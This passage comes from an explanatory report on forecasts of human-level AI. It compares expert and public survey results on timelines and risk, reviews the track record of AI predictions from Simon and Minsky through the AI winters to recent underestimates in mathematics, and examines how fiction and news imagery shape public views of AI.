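| How large will AI's impact be by 2040? (electricity = 8, the rise of humans = 10) | 8.1 | 7.3 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 35% | Forecasting Research Institute |
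| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 20% | 35% | Pew Research Center |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 42% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% | Pew Research Center |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall within 20 years | 39% | 64% | Pew Research Center |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers within 20 years | 62% | 33% | Pew Research Center |

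LEAP's public gave later dates than its experts, and the gap was wider with its superforecasters, who gave 2028 for the eight-hour tasks. Zhang and Dafoe found the reverse in 2018, when Americans expected HLMI sooner than experts did. Pew Research Center also found the public more inclined than experts to expect one broad ability from AI. Forty percent of American adults thought AI would probably be able to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of the experts thought this unlikely.

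One possible explanation for these results is that people need to know something about current systems to answer a question about eight-hour software tasks, but not to answer one about thinking. People who followed the subject in spring 2026 knew that the best score was already about an hour and a half and rising quickly, and before the survey closed METR had measured a new Anthropic model at just over three hours. Someone who knew none of this might reasonably guess a date ten years away. The same person, after a fluent conversation with a chatbot, may feel that it can almost think already. If this is right, the public expects impressive-sounding machines early because it knows little about the steps towards them.

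The public also expects AI to matter less. LEAP asks panellists to place AI's impact on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks credit cards as a technology of the decade, electricity as a technology of the century and agriculture as a technology of the millennium. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose by 0.20 among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public, so the gap widened while AI was progressing quickly.

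Whether experts or the public seem more worried about danger depends on how the question is asked. In Pew's survey, the public was more likely than the experts to expect "major harm to humans". In LEAP's, the experts gave a much higher chance of a major harm event. LEAP set a definite threshold of fifty deaths, fewer than in many plane crashes, and panellists most often imagined cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. An expert may think an event of that size is almost inevitable over 25 years but still consider "major harm to humans" unlikely, because the phrase sounds like harm to humanity. The two surveys also measured different things. Pew counted how many people thought harm likely, while LEAP took the median of the probabilities people gave. Critics who say experts are calmer than the public can therefore cite Pew, and advocates who say experts see dangers the public has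 missed can cite LEAP.

Experts are consistently more hopeful than the public about AI's benefits. Seventy-four percent of the experts Pew Research Center surveyed thought AI would probably make people more productive, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups agree more about particular harms. Half of the public and 61% of the experts expected AI to damage elections, and 73% of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers. University College London found the same pattern in 2024 when it surveyed AI researchers using questions from polls of the British public. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime as the three leading harms, but 36% of the public thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

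Experts gave almost the same answers to the two nearly identical questions about AI's overall impact (56% and 57.5%), but the public's answers were very different (17% and 42%). Other polls show that opinion did not become much more optimistic between 2024 and 2026, so the public's answers more likely differ because of how the samples were drawn. Pew draws its respondents at random from residential addresses. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who had been especially active in earlier research, and the institute reweights their answers to match the national population. Similar adjustments did not reliably correct the Prolific sample. The wider public's forecasts for software tasks might lag even further behind the experts' than LEAP's figures suggest, or they might give early dates like those found in other polls.

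### Why experts disagree about existential risk

Researchers vary a great deal in how likely they think the worst outcomes are. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more. Still, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

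The University College London survey seems to contradict this. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 researchers to questions that included "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first, at about 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to regard AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, and they criticise Grace's survey for asking researchers to predict catastrophe.

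The two results are compatible. A researcher who expects HLMI in 25 years, and gives a 5% chance of extinction after it arrives, may reasonably worry more about fraud this year. Respondents could name only one worry, so the question measured what came to mind first. Misinformation was also the most widespread worry in Grace's survey, where 86% of respondents considered it a substantial or extreme concern. Another 4% of the London sample named alignment and control, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and some of them may have had the same danger in mind as the 3%. Voters in Jain's poll answered similarly.

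Some researchers dismissed the danger as science fiction, as outsiders do. One respondent in the London survey worried about people misusing "stupid" AI, not about a murderous film computer like HAL 9000 or Skynet. Another complained that people either overhype AI or fear it "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". When Grace and colleagues asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of researchers answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yet many also took the risks seriously. One of the central worries of AI safety is that an advanced system will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. 54% of researchers thought this was at least a very important problem, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. So researchers who dismiss popular fears may still support the work that advocates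 recommend.

Field's survey offers an explanation for the split. The specialists' answers clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. People who picture a tool will ask who is using it and worry about criminals, employers and governments, while those who picture an agent will ask what it is trying to do. The two camps can agree about a system's abilities, so a better benchmark score will not necessarily bring their views closer.

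Familiarity with safety arguments is also part of the difference. Field found a link between knowledge and worry, and Grace and colleagues found a similar one in a much larger sample: researchers who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Neither survey can determine whether the knowledge or the worry came first. Most respondents in these surveys had not thought extensively about the subject. In Grace's survey, about 10% of researchers had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, and about 8% about its timing.

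Some of the disagreement about AI's danger comes from disagreement about how fast it will progress. In LEAP's ninth wave, experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the people alive. The median estimate was 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it could by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Two experts who agree about how dangerous such machines are would therefore report quite different risks if one of them expected slower progress.

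Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and the main AI companies in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

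In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher who attended a safety event in October 2026 suggests one reason for the difference. The field had earned a bad reputation by promising too much before the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, and academics responded by concentrating on rigorous results and avoiding predictions. Company researchers see systems that nobody outside their companies has used, and they have a financial interest in believing that their work will change the world. Either could explain why they expect more. The researcher also notes that academics now find it very hard to name a task that AI surely won't manage soon. Some say that AI will surpass people at every mental task soon enough, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

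### Who replies, and whether building AI helps people to forecast it

Most experts invited to these surveys do not respond. Grace's survey had a response rate of 15%, which is normal for a large survey of specialists. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the London survey, but that figure includes everyone who started it. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people they emailed.

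Low response rates matter only if those who reply think differently from those who don't. Sarma and colleagues warn that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more likely to answer. As precautions against bias, Grace and colleagues paid respondents, revealed little about the topic in the invitation and compared how often different groups replied. They found no large bias. Few of their respondents had thought hard about the subject, which also suggests that the survey didn't mostly attract enthusiasts and alarmists.

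Letting people choose whether to take part can greatly affect a survey's results. The AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting very fast progress, invited anyone to predict AI developments on its website. According to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median respondent expected AI to be better than humans at every mental task by 2030. The researchers in Grace's survey gave 2047, although their definition also included physical work.

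The mix of men and women in a sample also affects its results. Among Pew Research Center's experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the sample were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the same opinions would have produced a figure of about 50%. Pew did not weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts.

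Even a perfect sample would only show what AI researchers think, and they may not be good at forecasting. They know which methods work and which problems are stuck, and company researchers often know results months before anyone else. But when AGI arrives also depends on investment, chip supply, regulation and the cost of running the systems, and a specialist in computer vision has no particular knowledge of these. Grace and colleagues make the same point about their respondents, who "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". They add that the framing effects are evidence of poor accuracy. If a harmless change of wording moves a group's answer by 69 years, at least one of the answers must be badly wrong.

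Averaging many poor guesses can produce a decent one if their errors point in different directions, but it does not remove an error they all share. If every researcher is professionally reluctant to make bold predictions, surveying more of them will not help. The framing effects are shared errors, since they moved the whole group in the same direction.

Superforecasters are the obvious alternative to AI specialists, since they have shown skill at forecasting in general. In a 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for the AI experts. By 2026, they predicted AGI slightly earlier than LEAP's experts did and gave a higher chance of a major harm event. So far their record on AI is no better than the specialists'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion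 Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's 38 near-term questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the latest progress by more than AI experts had.

Skill at short-range questions also does not show whose AGI date to trust. When the research organisation Epoch AI scored a set of forecasts about AI in 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

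## The record of past predictions

The best reason to doubt forecasts of human-level AI is that the field's founders made such forecasts and were wrong. People who remember those failures have a reason to be sceptical that doesn't depend on films about robots.

### What the founders of AI predicted

Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs, told an audience in 1957 that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected them to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", and a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the prediction.

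The mathematician I. J. Good was more open about his uncertainty, but no more accurate. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between 1972 and 1989. The guess applied only if someone built such a brain within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He expected the machine to design a better one, at which point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". In 1962 he named 1978 as the year. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

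Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, predicted in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

Muehlhauser (2016) traced these predictions to their original texts for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know whether past failures were a reason to discount new forecasts. Some of the most quoted predictions were less bold in context. Critics often cite Simon's 1960 statement that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" as a forecast of complete automation by 1980. But in the same passage he expected people to keep some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and jobs that depend on meeting others face to face, because machines would have the smallest advantage there. It isn't clear that he meant anything like HLMI.

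Another famous prediction may be a fabrication. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article was unreliable in other ways. It called Alan Turing "Ronald", and it said that a robot which could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the Moon for months unaided. Minsky later claimed that he had agreed with John McCarthy, who said it could take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record that Muehlhauser found of Minsky taking this view is from 1981, so Minsky may have misremembered his earlier views as more cautious than they were.

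Most early AI papers gave no date, so the famous optimists may not have been typical. The best evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. Only about a quarter were as optimistic as the founders, so the famous quotations exaggerate what experts believed. But most of the experts were still too early, since 59% expected it by 2022.

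Some people saw the difficulty at the time. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that computers would read print faster than people. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a type of computer that did not yet exist. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI researchers' methods. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's argument poor, but judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. These sceptics pointed to particular things that the programs could not do, rather than rejecting the idea because it sounded strange.

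### The Lighthill report and the AI winters

Funders lost patience in stages. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none would be able to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. Then the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's academic science. He concluded in his 1973 report that no part of the field had had the major impact its researchers had promised.

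Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among ten options at each step has to examine a thousand sequences to look three steps ahead, and ten billion to look ten steps ahead. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore be useless on a real one. After the report, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The US military's research agency cut its AI funding at about the same time.

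Such collapses are called AI winters, a term coined by AI researchers. At a panel in 1984, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that expectations had again risen too high and that disappointment could bring on an "AI Winter". Researchers had reason to criticize each other's optimism. McDermott had written in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery".

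McDermott was worried about the enthusiasm for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. One of them, which configured orders for new computers, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and then its market collapsed too.

The boom of the 1980s was mainly about selling business software, though people sometimes tell this history as the same prediction failing twice. Researchers who later searched for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from the years 1971 to 1992, all extrapolated from the growth of computing power. The first winter is also less clear-cut than its name suggests, since the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in his history of the field, called the decade from 1975 "boomtimes". The winters are good evidence that AI researchers oversold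 their work, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because few researchers made any after 1973.

### A study of 95 forecasts

The best-known attempt to measure the record came from people who were worried about AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed forecasts that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered by searching the literature back to 1950. Of the 257 predictions about AI in the collection, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.

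The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. They also clustered, with 34 of the 95 falling between 16 and 25 years after the forecaster was writing. That is close enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that nobody can check the forecast for most of a career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

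Their most quoted conclusion was that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. They found that 34% of expert forecasts and 39% of non-expert forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Their explanation is plausible. People become good at judgements they make repeatedly and get quick feedback on, but someone who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI gets no feedback for decades.

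The comparison rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace pointed out that the column Armstrong and Sotala had read as marking experts recorded the type of argument behind each forecast, and they agreed that they had misread it. They had also found that the 15 forecasts that had already failed looked like the rest. But a forecast from 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date less than 42 years away, so the failed forecasts were bound to be short-range.

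The sample may also be unrepresentative. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts from individuals came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one man's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The compilers moved in some of the same circles and might have found quite different forecasts if they had known more machine learning researchers.

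The study is therefore weak evidence about how AI experts compare with other people. Its finding that forecasters disagree by half a century is more reliable, because forecasts that far apart cannot all be close to the truth. Its argument about feedback is also more reliable than the comparison.

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Critics of AI safety advocates argue that warnings of disaster are easy to make and hard to check. If people have raised alarms about most new technologies and the disasters have seldom come, a listener learns almost nothing from one more alarm. The predicted date of an AI disaster is also easy to postpone, so the person who gave the warning never has to be proved wrong. At a conference in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo argued that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. The journalist Kevin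 Roose added that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world had not ended.

Guo's examples are poor. Some Victorian doctors thought the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires, which were killing people. Neither group expected the end of the world. In 2008, plaintiffs sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, claiming it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But this alarm came from outside the field, and physicists explained why it was wrong.

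Experts themselves have warned of catastrophe less often. Physicists warned about nuclear weapons, and few people think they were foolish to do so, even though no nuclear war has happened yet. Programmers warned that computers would fail in January 2000, when two-digit years rolled over. They spent years fixing the problem and little went wrong, but countries that had prepared much less also had little trouble. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers later resumed the work under safety rules, and the feared epidemics never came. It is hard to know how much the precautions achieved in the last two cases.

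The best precedent for the critics is a prediction about famine. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Ehrlich was a qualified scientist, but he was badly wrong, and people still remember the error because he gave a date.

Most of the failed predictions of when AI would arrive came from people who were promising benefits. Simon and Minsky thought intelligent machines would be useful, so their missed dates were not false alarms. The important exception is I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would arrive within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He was wrong about the date, but his worry about control concerned what would happen if someone built the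 machine, so its failure to appear by 2000 did not test that worry.

A warning with no date cannot be proved wrong, so it cannot earn its author credit for accuracy either. Politicians also need to know roughly when a danger will arrive to rank it against others. Some advocates do give dates. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, predicted that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, a forecast that cannot be proved wrong before 2043. One of his earlier forecasts was wrong. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals kept training them, and radiologists remained in demand.

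Advocates have also damaged their credibility with proposals that assumed danger too early. In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society recommended strict controls, including possible pauses, for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. Models already in public use had passed that threshold without causing a catastrophe. Opponents can easily present a precautionary proposal like this as a prediction of disaster, even though it isn't one.

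### Forecasts that were too slow

Since about 2020 the notable errors have mostly been in the opposite direction, and the clearest cases are in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

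About a year later, in September 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. In November, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem in the proof was exactly the hypothesis as experts had stated it. They then ran the proof through several checking programs, two of which are formally guaranteed not to accept a false proof.

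One surprise does not refute a forecast of 10%, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The prize rules also require at least two years between publication and payment, and many of the experts who gave low numbers thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. That does not explain the forecasts for 2040, where a quarter of the experts still put the chance below 30%.

Many justified their predictions by pointing out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others argued that current AI methods could apply known techniques but could not produce the new concepts these problems require. One quoted the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. Dreyfus had made a similar argument about the programs of the 1960s and had been right for decades.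 But such an argument has to be made again for each new kind of program, and this time it failed within about a year.

Even close observers had little warning that the Riemann hypothesis was about to be proved. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried to prove it and failed. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a certain function, and Claude raised the share of zeros proven to behave as it predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. The proof appeared three months later. Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem in 2012 to illustrate how hard it is to predict when someone will have a new idea.

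The same pattern appears on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very difficult math problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert expected AI to reach 75% on the first three tiers by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. The fourth tier is much harder, and the best model scored about 5% on it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The panel's experts had not forecast the fourth tier, but a model that can solve nearly all of it would presumably score well above 75% on the easier three.

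Forecasts about software have also gone out of date quickly. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR had already measured a model at just over three hours.

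Forecasts of AGI itself have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues found that over about five years, surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all shifted towards earlier dates. On Metaculus, some estimates went from about 50 years away to about five. If forecasters use their evidence well, the direction of their next revision should not be predictable, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they were reacting too slowly. The run is not conclusive evidence of this, since a single large surprise such as ChatGPT could have shifted all the forecasts at once.

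Not every forecast underestimated the pace of progress. Open Philanthropy examined a Metaculus tournament on AI progress in which forecasters, despite prize money, only narrowly beat chance, and it found no clear pattern behind the biggest misses. Murphy and colleagues noted that leaders of the top AI companies had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but 2026 is nearly over and no machine can yet do every job. Mathematics may also be a special case, because a computer can check a proof, which lets a model practise on problems with definite answers. Managing a hospital ward offers no such check, so experts who underestimated progress in mathematics may not be making the same mistake about HLMI.

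### What a missed date implies about the next one

Decades of failed predictions should lower a person's confidence that human-level AI will arrive by any given year, but by less than people tend to suppose. Someone in 1959 might have given even odds, as Good roughly did, that it would arrive within a hundred years, with each year equally likely, or 0.5% per year. If she learned nothing else by the end of 2026, 67 years without human-level AI should cut her estimate of arrival by 2059 from 50% to about 25%. But that 25% covers only 33 years, so her estimate for each remaining year, including the next, should rise from 0.5% to about 0.75%.

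People who study AI for a living have predicted advances both too early and too late. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anyone with an AI timeline should make it much less certain, and this advice still holds despite the error in their spreadsheet. Someone who expects human-level AI around 2060 and widens her range has to give more probability to 2030 as well as to 2100. An outsider who infers from the failed predictions of Simon and Minsky that human-level AI is at least fifty years away is also making a confident forecast, and people who made similar forecasts about mathematics in 2025 were wrong within about a year.

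## What fiction and news coverage taught people to expect

Few people outside AI have read the forecasts of Simon or Good, but almost everyone has seen a film about an intelligent machine. Some critics blame such films for making people too afraid of AI, and others for making a serious subject look silly. Studies show that people get some of their images of AI from fiction, but find that fiction has only small effects on how people feel about AI. Hardly anyone has tested whether fiction makes people doubt that intelligent machines will arrive.

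### What the stories have in common

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and a Cambridge research centre held four workshops on stories about AI. More than 150 people took part, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The Royal Society's report on the workshops, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, concludes that English-language stories usually give AI a human body and tend to be either wildly hopeful or melodramatically frightening. The frightening plot predates Hollywood's interest in it. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", ends with the robots destroying their masters.

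The workshops offered several explanations for the pattern. The easiest way to fit a machine into a human drama on film is to give it a human shape. Stories also need conflict, and a perfect world is dull. Studios prefer to pay for films that resemble earlier successes, which helps explain the Terminator sequels. These reasons concern storytelling and money, so the number of killer robots on screen is no evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous. The pattern is also not universal. According to the Royal Society, the best-known intelligent machine in Japan is Doraemon, a friendly robot cat.

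These conclusions are expert opinions, reached without a count of the stories. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two of the Cambridge researchers, more systematically surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For instance, people hope that AI will let them live forever, and fear that they will stop being human in the process.

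### How the British public responded to the stories

*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 British adults about these hopes and fears, with results weighted to represent the population. Respondents read one sentence about each hope or fear and rated it on ten-point scales. The table counts only people who chose one of the three most extreme points on the relevant side of the scale.

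| Hope or fear | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease (hope) | Do more everyday tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
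| Gratification (hope) | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | Become better company than people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope) | Provide smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising (fear) | Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

Many respondents took the uprising story seriously. Only 16% thought it unlikely, about half as many as thought it likely, and roughly a fifth expected it to affect them in their lifetimes. But the sentence they read was much milder than a film plot. Someone could agree that computers might become "more powerful than us" without imagining a revolt.

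The survey also gives little sign that people got these ideas from films. When asked to describe AI to a friend, 25% of the 622 people who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. Better-off and better-educated respondents were more likely than others to have heard of the uprising story (47% against 39%). This surprised Cave and colleagues, because British tabloids often put a picture of a Terminator beside harmless news about AI. If people had learned the story from those pictures, one might expect worse-off and less educated respondents to have heard of it more often.

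### Whether fiction changes what people believe

Americans mention fiction more readily. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Eleven percent named science fiction, and 29% mentioned robots. But thinking of a film first doesn't mean that it changed someone's opinion.

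Six months later, the researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again. People who often watched science fiction had become neither more nor less supportive of AI than comparable people who did not. Viewing was linked to support only in combination with other habits. Science fiction fans who also followed technology news ended up more supportive than other followers of that news, while fans who often talked about technology with friends ended up much less supportive than fans who never did. These combinations explained less than one percent of the differences in people's support, and they are only associations, since the researchers didn't decide who watched what.

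*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that the same team ran within the first round of interviews. They randomly assigned each person a set of pictures, a short text, both or neither. Some people saw Skynet's logo, a Terminator and the Avengers villain Ultron. Others saw household robots or the voice assistants Alexa and Siri. The texts described AI as a way to improve lives, as a danger that "could spell the end of humanity", or as both.

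The frightening pictures had no effect on their own and seemed to matter only alongside a matching text. On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, people who saw the film villains and read the warning scored 2.22, while people who saw Alexa and Siri and read the hopeful text scored 2.70. This is evidence of a causal effect, but only on answers given immediately after a single brief exposure. One more picture may not change the views of someone who has watched killer robots on screen for thirty years.

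The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young found something similar when they studied opinion about autonomous weapons. They reported in Good Authority that, in a survey of 1,000 Americans, calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition. Asking half the sample about science fiction films before asking about the weapons had no overall effect either. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially when the film questions came first. The experiment can show that the order of questions affected these fans, but not that years of watching films had made them oppose the weapons.

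A whole film may do more than a picture. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, 56 adults watched either *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his robot helper, or a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what a humanoid robot is, both afterward and two weeks later. This is the best evidence that a film can cause a lasting change, but the sample was small, the robot was friendly, and the experiment did not test fear of AI.

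*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,222 Americans. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. The paper also reports a link between believing in a takeover and considering screen AI realistic, but its counts don't support this link well. Of those who thought screen AI realistic, 24% believed in a takeover, compared with 19% of those who thought it unrealistic. With groups of that size, a gap this large would appear by chance nearly one time in five. A more reliable difference is that people who thought screen AI realistic were less likely to think AI could replace human workers (54%, compared with 69% of those who thought it unrealistic).

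None of these studies measured whether fiction makes people think intelligent machines will never come. The nearest evidence concerns other subjects and is conflicting. In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy (2025) surveyed 1,015 Americans about copying minds into computers and making other planets habitable. People who felt more immersed in science fiction when they watched it thought both technologies were more likely. This is a correlation, and people who already expect such technologies may enjoy the films more. Appel and colleagues describe an experiment in which David Rapp and others put the same information into ordinary and fantastic stories. Readers later used the information to answer questions about the real world, but less often when the story was fantastic. An unrealistic setting can therefore make people discount a claim, though the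 experiment was not about AI.

This evidence suggests a small effect on the general public's fear and almost none on its doubt. That fits the earlier finding that only about one percent of Americans gave science fiction as a reason for rejecting the warning about extinction. Journalists, officials and academics may respond differently because they have reputations to protect, but nobody seems to have run comparable studies on them.

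### Terminator pictures in the news

Advocates have complained for years about the pictures editors choose. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalled that at first "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". The Royal Society likewise said, without giving a count, that the Terminator was the image of choice for many British news outlets when they discussed AI safety. It suggested that editors short of time and money use pictures readers already know.

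*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) examined 818 images from articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines and found fewer robots than these complaints suggest. People made up 44% of the objects pictured in 2019 and robots 16%. In the year after ChatGPT appeared, the share of robots fell to 7%, perhaps because journalists now had a real product to show. Almost all the remaining robots were humanoid. The paper cites a contrasting automated analysis of articles on a website about AI, which found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019.

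The German figures don't refute Javorsky. They cover serious newspapers but no tabloids, and they include every kind of article about AI, such as profiles of company managers and reports on medical software. An editor who illustrates those articles with a photograph of a person may still choose a picture of the Terminator for an article about extinction. If so, the pictures would affect AI safety advocates much more than other people who talk about AI. A count limited to articles about the advocates' warnings would show whether editors do this.

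News coverage has been more positive about AI in its words than in its pictures. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, found that most coverage in three newspapers and on one cable network was positive. Brewer and colleagues found the same in 2020, when 55% of news coverage presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger that could get out of control. People who learned about AI mainly from the news would have had more reason to expect useful products than a catastrophe.

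### The film villain and the badly specified goal

Fiction can mislead people about AI risk by giving them a vivid but wrong picture of the danger, usually a malevolent robot. That picture can produce fear, but it can also produce doubt, since people who find the robot ridiculous may think they have refuted the warning. Fiction can also lead people to treat the whole subject as entertainment and never examine the argument, which produces only doubt.

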